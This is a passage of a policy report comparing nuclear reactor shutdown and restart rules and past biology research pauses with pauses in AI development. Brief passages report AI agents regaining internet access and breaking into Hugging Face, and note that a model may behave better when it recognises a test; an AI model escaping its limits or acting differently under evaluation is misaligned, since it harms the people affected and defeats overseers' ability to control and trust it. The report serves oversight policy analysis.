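7. Whoever can authorise the restart must answer the advice in writing before work resumes, accepting each recommendation or giving a reason for rejecting it. The adviser may publish that answer, with the agreed redactions.

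## How nuclear operators stop and seek approval

An AI developer that wants outside advice on a pause has to negotiate the terms, often during a crisis. The operator of an American nuclear power plant settles most of these terms years earlier, when it applies for a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that oversees reactor safety. The licence specifies which conditions require the operator to shut down the reactor, how many hours it has to do so, and when it needs permission to restart it. The NRC can fine an operator that violates these requirements or withdraw its licence.

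### When a reactor must shut down

The stopping rules are in the technical specifications, which *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* (Lochbaum, 2013) describes as Appendix A to the operating licence. The operator proposes them based on its own safety analysis, and the NRC decides whether to accept them. The US federal regulation *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (eCFR) lists what they must contain.

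The most serious triggers are safety limits on quantities such as pressure and temperature, which protect the barriers that hold in radioactive material. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC, find the cause and record why the repair should prevent a repeat. The operator may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorises it so, in the terms used for AI, the NRC's consent is part of the restart threshold.

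The regulation requires operators to set automatic devices to correct a problem before the reactor reaches a safety limit. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, the cooling water is at about 2,250 pounds per square inch. The reactor shuts itself down at roughly 2,400, the designers built the cooling system for 2,500, and the safety limit is about 2,750. Engineers can choose these margins because they know how strong the steel is and how quickly the pressure can rise. Anthropic once had a safety buffer too, but dropped it because nobody could say how large it should be.

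The specifications also list the equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. When something on the list fails, the operator must shut down or take whatever remedial action the specifications allow. This rule applies much earlier than a safety limit because it responds to a missing safeguard, before anything dangerous has happened. The list includes the instruments that warn of serious deterioration in the cooling system's walls, so a broken monitor can require a shutdown even when the reactor is otherwise sound. Operators must also test their safety equipment regularly. Under similar rules, Anthropic would have had to test its biological-weapons filters regularly and stop its contractors' chats as soon as it found the gap.

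After a shutdown caused by failed equipment, the operator can usually restart the reactor without NRC approval once the equipment works again.

### A failed generator, hour by hour

A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. The pumps normally run on electricity from the grid, with at least two emergency diesel generators in reserve. In a 1980 letter to operators, the NRC explained that its standard specifications generally require every redundant part of a safety system to work, so that the system can survive any single failure. A plant with one broken generator still has backup power, but could lose it if another generator failed.

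Suppose that a generator fails a routine test at 8 a.m. on Monday. The NRC's model specifications for reactors designed by Westinghouse set these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the operator must have done |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | Checked the connections to the grid, a check it repeats every eight hours |
| Tuesday, 8 a.m. | Shown that the other generator does not share the fault, or started it successfully |
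| Thursday, 8 a.m. | Repaired the failed generator |
| Thursday, 2 p.m. | If the repair has failed, stopped the nuclear chain reaction |
| Friday, 8 p.m. | Cooled the reactor to below 200°F (93°C), known as cold shutdown |

The operator has 72 hours to repair a failed generator. If it misses that deadline, it must stop the chain reaction within six hours and reach cold shutdown within 36. If both generators fail, it has two hours to restore one before the same shutdown deadlines apply. Individual licences vary, and many operators have persuaded the NRC to allow 14 days for a single generator by showing that the extra risk is small. An operator can also ask for temporary relief, but the reactor must shut down on time unless the NRC grants it.

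Because no list can cover every failure, one plant's specifications, on file with the NRC, include a general clause for circumstances worse than those they list. The clause requires the reactor to go to hot shutdown immediately and to cold shutdown within the next 36 hours, unless repairs bring it back within the rules.

The operator gets time for repairs partly because shutting down has dangers of its own. It changes the flow of water and steam through the plant, and a mistake could cut off the water that carries heat away while a safety system is out of order. A study by the NRC compared this danger with that of continuing to run. It used older records showing 39 losses of this water supply in 66 reactor-years, or about 0.6 per reactor per year. At that rate, the chance of a loss during three more days of running is about 0.5%. If everything else is equal, an immediate shutdown is safer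 only if its own chance of causing such a loss is below 0.5%. Over 30 days the chance of a loss while running rises to almost 5%, so the case for shutting down gets stronger the longer the repair takes.

This reasoning does not apply to most AI training. A developer can save a partly trained model and resume later, and the interruption does not make the model more dangerous. A 72-hour repair allowance for a training run would mainly protect the company's schedule.

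### Which changes need approval

The safety analysis behind a licence is useful only while it still describes the plant. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* therefore restricts what an operator may alter alone. The operator needs a licence amendment before it makes a change or runs a test that would affect the technical specifications, or that would do any of the following:

1. Make an accident that the safety report already covers more than minimally more frequent.
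2. Make important safety equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction.
3. Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse.
4. Make the consequences of a known malfunction more than minimally worse.
5. Create the possibility of a new type of accident.
6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result.
7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material.
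8. Depart from the method of analysis that the operator used to show that the plant was safe.

Under the fifth and sixth criteria, a change requires approval if it could cause a new kind of failure. For example, an operator might replace two separate mechanical controllers with two computers running the same program. Each computer might be more reliable than the controller it replaced, but a single software error could now disable both.

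The eighth criterion prevents an operator from changing the calculation to get a more convenient answer. An operator may still use a different method if the NRC has approved it for that purpose, and may adjust the existing one if the results stay essentially the same or become more conservative. AI developers have no such restriction. Anthropic, for example, did not need outside approval when it revised its definition of dramatically accelerated AI progress.

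The weak point is that the operator decides whether its own change needs approval, as the NRC (1997) explained in a paper on the rule. The operator has to keep a written justification and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so a change may have been in use for nearly two years before the NRC receives the summary. Southern California Edison used this procedure for new steam generators at its San Onofre plant, although their design differed from the old ones in important ways. One of them leaked radioactive steam in January 2012 after less than a year of use, and the company permanently closed the plant in 2013. A long dispute followed over whether the company should have asked for a full review of the new design.

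The NRC wants to let operators use numerical tests of risk. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a proposal of 1 July 2026, which the agency hopes to make final around the end of the year or early in 2027. Under the proposal, a change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core, and the plant's total yearly chance would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. The second limit is needed because small changes add up. A plant at half the permitted total could make about 100 changes, each just under the first limit, before it reached the second limit. AI developers who require a new safety review only after a large improvement face the same problem, since a series of small improvements could avoid review.

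### Telling the regulator

The eCFR's *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires an operator that declares an emergency to notify state or local authorities and then the NRC, all within an hour. The rules allow an operator to depart from its technical specifications in an emergency to protect the public, but it must report the departure within an hour.

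An operator that starts a shutdown required by the specifications must report it to the NRC within four hours. In the generator example, an operator that began shutting down at 8 a.m. on Thursday would have to call by noon. The same deadline applies when the automatic protection system stops a running reactor unexpectedly, and when the operator plans a news release about a safety matter. The operator has eight hours to report that a plant is in an unanalysed condition that significantly reduces safety. eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* then requires a written report within 60 days.

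While an event continues, the operator must also immediately report any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", without waiting for an explanation. A similar duty might have revealed the early signs of the Hugging Face break-in sooner.

Operators have tried to relax the deadlines. In 2018 their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, asked the NRC to stop requiring immediate reports of events that were not emergencies. According to the NRC, the institute argued that operators already had procedures for telling the agency's resident inspectors, who work at each plant. The reports do duplicate what inspectors are told, but a central office can notice the same fault at several plants, which an inspector at one plant cannot. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) lists an update of these reporting rules among the changes the NRC proposed in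 September.

### Advice without a veto

The NRC also has a permanent outside adviser, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress established by law in 1957. According to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, its duty is to advise on the hazards of reactors and on whether proposed safety standards are adequate. It cannot block a licence. The NRC's regulations, in eCFR, make its advisory committees "advisory only" unless the law expressly provides otherwise. But the law does require the committee to review applications for new reactors and to make its reports public, so anyone can see its advice even if the commissioners reject it.

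ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee's letter on the July proposal, is a good example of useful advice. It supported the overhaul in general but warned that writing so many changes so quickly could produce contradictions between them. It also pointed out that the draft guidance did not make clear whether designers of very small reactors had to consider a surge in the chain reaction with no emergency shutdown, which in some designs could be much worse than a loss of cooling. The NRC could clarify the guidance before the rule took effect.

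A government that dislikes delay can weaken an adviser even if the adviser has no veto. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce its advisory committee, the ACRS, to the minimum required by law. The NRC published a rule to do so on 17 November 2026, which will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) explains that the committee will lose its automatic role in licence renewals and its three-yearly reviews of the NRC's safety research. It will also lose the right to recommend new rules to the NRC and receive a response within 90 days. The NRC can still ask it to study a particular question.

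The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the rule. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) that it would focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most". Concentrating on new designs is sensible for a committee that has had nine members over the past year. The loss of the 90-day response is harder to defend, because it lets the NRC leave unwelcome suggestions unanswered. The committee's remaining duties are safer because only Congress can remove them, whereas an AI company that creates an adviser by contract can end the arrangement when the contract expires.

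### Peer review and insurance

The NRC sets minimum standards, and an industry-run body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), tries to get operators to exceed them. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and operators founded INPO that December. They had seen that an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

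About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. The team, which includes experienced people from other operators, watches control-room crews, maintenance and training, and compares them with the best practice elsewhere. INPO discusses its findings with the plant's managers and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps its reports and ratings from the public so that staff will speak openly, although NRC officials can read the reports.

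At an annual meeting, INPO shows the heads of the companies how one another's plants were rated. A chief executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the peers whose opinion matters most, and they know that an accident there could lead to the loss of their own plants. INPO can also write to a company's board if its managers do not respond.

Insurance adds a financial incentive to this pressure. American operators insure their plants against damage mainly through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own. It requires them to belong to INPO and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. The discount is probably a weak incentive by itself. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces $960,000 of electricity a day at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, so a premium increase of $500,000 a year would cost about as much as half a day's shutdown. The threat of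 losing cover is much stronger, because the NRC requires operators to carry at least $1.06 billion of property insurance. Without that requirement, an operator that disliked its insurer's conditions could go uninsured.

### Peach Bottom

For several years, INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the plant, repeatedly promised improvements but changed little. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping, playing video games and reading for pleasure on duty.

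The company then had to convince the NRC that it was fit to restart, and INPO became much more influential. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company that Peach Bottom was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and blamed senior management as well as the operators. After the criticism became public, the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. That August the NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million and more than 30 of the operators smaller amounts. The NRC allowed the first reactor to restart in April 1989, two years after the order.

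INPO understood the problem before the NRC acted, and its letter helped remove managers whom a fine might have left in place. But its years of private criticism had achieved little while the plant was earning money, and the company took the criticism seriously once it could not run the plant without satisfying the regulator. An evaluator such as METR is in the position INPO was in during those years whenever a developer can read its advice and continue working.

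### Davis-Besse

A regulator may hesitate to use its power to stop a plant. Early in 2001, inspectors at another plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. On 3 August the NRC asked operators of similar reactors for information about their tubes. It expected operators of the most vulnerable reactors to complete inspections by the end of the year.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by 31 December 2001, but the agency never issued it. FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, wanted to keep it running until a refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002. The company argued that earlier inspections had shown the reactor to be safe, and agreed to shut down on 16 February, 47 days after the date in the draft order.

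In March 2002, workers found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held in the water, which was at a pressure of more than 2,000 pounds per square inch, and the lining had begun to bulge. An analysis for the NRC later estimated that the lining might have lasted another two to 13 months.

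The technical specifications already forbade the reactor to run with any leak through the wall of its cooling system. This rule failed to stop the reactor because nobody had established where the water was coming from, and total unexplained leakage was well below its separate limit. Staff had seen signs of trouble, though. They had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid in 2000, and by late 2001 they were replacing clogged air filters every day or two instead of about once a month. INPO's reviewers had also visited while the damage was growing but did not discover it.

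The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency, found in December 2002 that the NRC's wish to limit FirstEnergy's costs had strongly influenced its decision to wait. The agency had in effect demanded proof of danger before closing a plant, although the law required reasonable assurance that the plant was safe. The weak evidence should therefore have counted against FirstEnergy. If the NRC had enforced its date, it would have found the damage almost seven weeks earlier.

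Davis-Besse stayed closed until March 2004, and repairs and replacement electricity cost about $600 million. In April 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, the largest in its history but less than 1% of that cost. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about past inspections. Courts later convicted two former employees. A rule for AI pauses could guard against the same mistake by keeping the original deadline in force during negotiations and requiring whoever extends it to explain publicly why the evidence is sufficient.

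### International reviews

Countries can also invite experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body. Since 1982 the agency has sent international teams to review individual plants for up to three weeks. The teams give the government recommendations and normally return about 18 months later to check what the operator has done. Separate IAEA missions examine national regulators.

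These safety missions cannot close a plant, and a government can decline to invite one. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, proposed reviews of randomly chosen plants, but governments adopted an action plan that kept the missions voluntary. The agency has stronger rights when it checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, because most countries have accepted those inspections by treaty.

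### What carries over to AI

Much of the nuclear system depends on physics that engineers understand well. They can calculate how much pressure a pipe will hold, test samples of the same steel and install an automatic shutdown below the limit. A developer could not set a reliable safety limit for an AI model just by choosing a number, and a model, unlike a reactor, may behave better when it recognises a test. Rules that require operators to act when a safeguard is missing are easier to copy, because a developer can check whether monitoring is working without knowing exactly how dangerous the model is.

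Nuclear oversight is also easier because there are few places to watch. The United States has fewer than 100 power reactors, at around 55 sites, and an operator cannot hide one or move it quickly. Large AI training runs need large data centres, which inspectors could also find, but a thief or employee can copy a finished model to computers elsewhere. Reactor parts usually wear out slowly, so a 72-hour repair allowance can be safe, whereas OpenAI's agents went from regaining internet access to breaking into Hugging Face within days.

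The licence is the part that AI developers most clearly lack. A nuclear operator that loses its licence cannot legally run a plant worth billions of dollars, which is why Philadelphia Electric had to listen. Peer review also had an advantage in 1979 because most American electricity companies served separate areas and had little to lose by showing one another how they worked. AI developers compete for the same customers, so a visiting engineer from a rival could learn what the host wants to hide. Independent evaluators such as METR avoid some of that difficulty, but they lack first-hand experience of running a frontier developer, whereas INPO's visitors have first-hand experience of running a plant.

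AI proposals have nevertheless borrowed several parts of the system or arrived at similar ones. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They wanted a body that could inspect and restrict developers, which is much closer to the IAEA's weapons inspections than to its safety missions. METR's plan for logging and investigating incidents resembles nuclear event reporting, except that no regulator would receive the reports. Embedded evaluators closely resemble the NRC's resident inspectors. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, like the generator clock, defaults to stopping when time runs out.

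These borrowed practices mostly concern noticing a danger and stopping. None of the developers that paused in 2026 adopted the NRC's rule that a reactor which has exceeded a safety limit must stay shut down until someone outside the company authorises a restart.

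## How biologists have paused and reviewed dangerous research

In 1974 geneticists stopped some of their experiments, although no regulator could close a genetics laboratory over a risky experiment the way the NRC can close a reactor. Two later pauses in American biology also began without a new law. Each of the three pauses covered a whole class of experiments, like a moratorium, but had a stated condition for ending, like a conditional pause. Advocates of an AI pause often cite such precedents, as the Future of Life Institute did in its 2023 letter.

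| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 bird flu | Gain-of-function funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | July 1974 | January 2012 | October 2014 |
| Trigger | Worry about planned experiments | Two finished studies awaiting publication | Accidents at government laboratories |
| Who called it | 11 scientists | 39 flu researchers | The White House |
| What stopped | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Work that made H5N1 spread more easily among mammals | New federal money for making three kinds of virus more dangerous |
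| Main advisers | An international conference, then a federal committee | A US biosecurity board and the World Health Organization | The same board, the National Academies and a contractor |
| Restart condition | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Time to explain the work and review the rules | A new federal policy |
| Planned length | Until a meeting in early 1975 | 60 days | Under a year |
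| Actual length | Seven months for most of the work | A year | 38 months |

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In 1973 researchers put an engineered loop of DNA carrying a gene for antibiotic resistance into the bacterium *E. coli*, which copied it. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped laboratory strain might have passed its new genes to other bacteria there. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already held back one of his own experiments after a colleague warned him that it might endanger laboratory staff.

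*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The paper also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

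The signatories admitted that they were acting on potential risks, with little experimental data. They wanted the pause to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition mattered because nobody could have measured the hazards in seven months.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most recombinant DNA research resume, with containment to match the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment ranged from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks, filtered exhaust air and a shower on the way out. The precautions would start strict and loosen as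 knowledge improved. A few experiments remained off limits, including those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar terms. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment (P1 to P4) and a level of biological containment (EK1 to EK3). Biological containment means using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At level EK2, no more than about one in 100 million could be expected to survive.

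That limit explains why the guidelines also restricted some experiments to 10 litres. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, estimated that a typical laboratory accident involved a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If 1,000 escaped, the chance that even one would survive was about 1 in 100,000. But 10 litres of dense culture can hold some 10 trillion bacteria, and spilling that much would leave about 100,000 survivors. A safeguard that works well for one copy of something dangerous can fail when there are many copies, and the same is true of a monitor that misses one AI agent in a thousand.

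Some experiments that were allowed to restart still had to wait for somebody to invent the EK2 or EK3 safeguards they required. By January 1977, according to Singer, NIH had certified only three combinations of bacterium and DNA carrier at the EK2 level, and nobody had submitted one for EK3.

### Who reviewed the work

The NIH committee that wrote the guidelines also interpreted them and advised on exceptions, while a local biosafety committee oversaw the work at each university. The Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out that the first guidelines applied only to research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, but private companies did not have to follow them.

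Some cities intervened, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose council halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in July 1976. The council appointed a review board of local residents, who spent several months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, and the council wrote these into law in February 1977. The residents had no expertise in genetics, but they reached a workable decision. Their approval may have reassured the public more than NIH's did because they had no experiments of their own to protect.

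Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, found the process much messier than the usual story of Asilomar suggests. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalled that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". NIH therefore issued its guidelines before finishing the environmental study that the law appeared to require. It then faced two lawsuits, and members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, though none became law.

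The guidelines needed revision within six months, but the revision took two and a half years. NIH had promised to review them at least annually but had set no procedure for changing them, so opponents could contest each step. It had also consulted too few relevant experts. Most of the committee's members were biologists, but Fredrickson thought it had especially lacked experts on infection, who could have explained how unlikely the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic.

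The version of the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, relaxed containment for others and included a procedure for further changes. The government also added more members of the public to the committee that advised on the guidelines. A threshold for restarting AI development needs a similar amendment procedure, and someone outside the company should approve any loosening of the threshold, since it may benefit the developer.

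### The bird flu studies

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both teams had NIH funding and had finished their experiments and submitted papers to journals before the main outside review began.

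The reviewer was the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts that advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In December 2011 it recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), from the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, reprints the official statements, which describe this advice as non-binding. By then the board could advise only on publication, because the viruses already existed. A developer that consults outsiders only when a model is ready for release likewise consults them too late to advise on whether to build it.

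On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on this kind of work. According to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, the board's chairman, Paul Keim, had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, modelling it partly on the recombinant DNA pause.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people together in Geneva that February. They concluded that withholding the details would not work. The methods were already well known, so a skilled scientist could probably guess what was missing, and nobody had a secure way to share the full papers with the health officials who needed them. They also recommended that the pause continue until authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work.

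In March the board reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, unpublished data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some corrections (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought the papers did not show how to make a virus both airborne and highly lethal. They also feared secrecy would discourage other countries from cooperating on flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could help someone do serious harm soon, while its benefits for tracking the disease were uncertain.

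The board had learned more by the time it reversed its first recommendation, so the reversal doesn't show that the recommendation was foolish. The case also shows why an adviser should publish its votes and the minority's reasons. Anyone reading the findings can see that a third of the voting members still saw a serious danger in one of the papers.

### How the bird flu pause ended

The pause was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. The researchers had stopped to allow time to explain the benefits of their work, describe their safety measures and let governments review their rules. In January 2013 Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013), in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, declared that some countries had met these aims and others were close. They told scientists not to restart where governments had not yet decided on rules for the research, which included the United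 States and American-funded work abroad. They argued that H5N1 might become airborne in nature, so the benefits of studying an airborne strain outweighed the risks.

CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports several concerns about restarting the research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called the restart "premature and irresponsible" because nobody independent had compared the risks with the benefits. He complained that scientists and funders with a stake in the work had dominated the meetings. An editorial in *Nature* called for the formal, quantitative risk assessment that the nuclear industry uses. Michael Osterholm, a member of the advisory board, trusted the two teams but worried that less careful laboratories might copy them.

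Ebright's criticism points to a flaw in the condition for restarting the research. The researchers could meet it by explaining the benefits, describing their precautions and waiting for governments to review the rules, even if nobody found out whether the risk was acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic nearly made the same mistake when they restarted training in 2026 after adding safeguards.

A month later, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued rules for funding such work. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that a proposal had to meet seven criteria and be approved by officials above the funding agency. The first criterion was that the virus could arise naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would probably never exist unless scientists built it, studying it offers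 little protection and adds a new danger.

The same principle could help an AI developer decide which dangerous behaviours to create for study. Under it, the developer could train a small model to deceive its testers if ordinary training seemed likely to produce deception anyway, but could not build a harmful ability that nobody expected to arise otherwise.

The rules were also weak because they applied only to H5N1 and, from August 2013, H7N9. They did not cover a study that made a third strain, H7N1, airborne in ferrets without making it less deadly. Wain-Hobson (2014) criticised that study in *An Avian H7N1 Gain-of-Function Experiment of Great Concern*, while three other virologists defended it as worth the risk.

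### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The government's own pause followed a series of accidents in 2014. Federal laboratories shipped live anthrax that staff thought was dead, contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and discovered forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but they showed that even the best-equipped laboratories made serious mistakes.

Scientists disagreed about what to do. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until someone had assessed the risks and benefits objectively. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that its benefits were too unpredictable to measure accurately beforehand.

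On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe lung disease. These experiments were usually called "gain of function" research, although the term covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The government also stopped work already under way on contracts and asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

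NIH first identified 18 projects that might qualify for the pause, according to the U.S. Government (2014) in November. The number paused eventually reached 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Agency heads could exempt work that was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security", and NIH allowed 10 of the 21 projects to continue, leaving 11 on hold. Since nearly half of the projects were exempted, the pause was probably too broad or the test for an exemption too easy, though the exemptions may all have been justified.

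The pause affected little research overall. The Congressional Research Service compared the 18 grants and contracts first identified as affected with the 1,008 grants that one NIH institute issued in the 2013 financial year. But it warned that scientists might leave the field or that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions.

The government had planned to hear from its advisers within six months and to write a policy in another three. The advisory board took 19 months to deliver its recommendations, partly because the government had also commissioned a long risk-benefit analysis from a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and two scientific meetings. Writing and adopting the policy took another 19 months. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017.

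The extra time produced the independent analysis that critics had found lacking in 2013. But officials faced no consequences for running past the planned year, so they were under no pressure to finish. For the 11 halted projects, a slow decision had the same effect as a refusal. An AI developer's managers would be unlikely to accept an open-ended pause in a large training run, and might restart it before the advice arrived. Fixed dates for each stage of the review would reduce that risk and limit the wait.

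### The review system and its four projects

The new HHS system dropped the list of named viruses. It covered any enhanced pathogen that was likely to spread widely among people and likely to cause serious disease, whatever organism the scientists started with. Epstein considers this a significant advance because the rule was based on the risk a pathogen posed. An equivalent rule for AI would apply to any model likely to reach a dangerous capability, regardless of its size or how it was trained.

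Some researchers objected that they could not know an experiment's result beforehand. Epstein replies that a review has to rely on reasonable expectations, since waiting for the result would mean finishing the experiment before deciding whether it should be done.

A panel from across the department then judged each proposal on eight criteria, including scientific merit, safer alternatives, the laboratory's competence, and ethics. NIH could not fund a proposal that the panel rejected, whereas the biosecurity board had only given advice in 2011.

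The panel rarely had anything to judge. In seven years it reviewed four proposals:

- It approved two, both left over from the pause, after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits.
- NIH funded only the less dangerous parts of the third.
- The panel did not approve the fourth, in 2024.

Epstein found this number surprisingly low. In a survey of American biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents (17%) said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some probably misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. Alternatively, most of the relevant research may never have reached the panel.

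The panel reviewed only the projects the funding agency sent it, and an agency that wanted to support a project had some reason to interpret the definition narrowly. NIH decided, for example, that a grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not need the panel's review. Instead, it required the researchers to stop work and tell NIH if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

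The threshold for stopping was clear and numerical, but NIH relied on the grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, to report crossing it. In 2021 NIH concluded that EcoHealth had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH has said that the viruses in this project were genetically too different to have produced the one that causes COVID-19. A reviewer with the power to stop dangerous work also needs the power to look for it, rather than relying only on researchers' reports, for example by inspecting a random sample of the projects that others have classified as safe.

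### The 2025 order

A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. It combined the rules on enhanced pathogens with those on other research open to misuse, though Epstein criticised it for leaving out the No Blue Sky principle. On 5 May, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until then. His order also ended federal funding for this research in "countries of concern" such as China. Violators could lose eligibility for federal grants for up to five years.

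By August NIH had suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis. Supporters of the order considered it an overdue response to the possibility that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory. Many microbiologists objected that its definition was so vague that it could include ordinary research on diseases people already have. The new policy was not ready by its September 2025 deadline, so this suspension also lasted longer than planned.

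The order also tried to close the oldest gap in the system, which was that every American policy since 1976 had applied mainly to government-funded research. It called for a strategy, due within 180 days, to cover the rest, and acknowledged that this might require legislation.

### Stopping before the technology is ready

Pausing early can be easier, because fewer people have built careers or companies on the work. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. The girls could pass the changes to their children. Most specialists thought the technique far too unreliable to use on people, and a Chinese court later sentenced He to three years in prison.

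In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis and 16 others, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on using heritable editing to make children. Laboratory research could continue if nobody started a pregnancy, and so could editing that patients would not pass on. For a fixed period, perhaps five years, no country would allow any use. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it took three steps:

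1. It gave public notice and consulted other countries for a set time, perhaps two years.
2. It judged openly that the medical, scientific and ethical case was strong enough.
3. It established that its own society broadly agreed.

Other countries could object to the use but not forbid it, so their role was advisory, but the delay was compulsory. The delay would still be useful because it would give critics time to organise before the first patient was treated.

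Francis Collins, then director of NIH, supported the proposal. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the editing technique CRISPR, preferred strict regulation and worried that a moratorium would last indefinitely and leave no path to responsible use. The proposal's fixed term and three steps partly addressed this objection. Countries never adopted the proposal as a formal agreement, although many already banned the practice and the WHO urged regulators everywhere not to allow it for the time being. In 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, while start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing.

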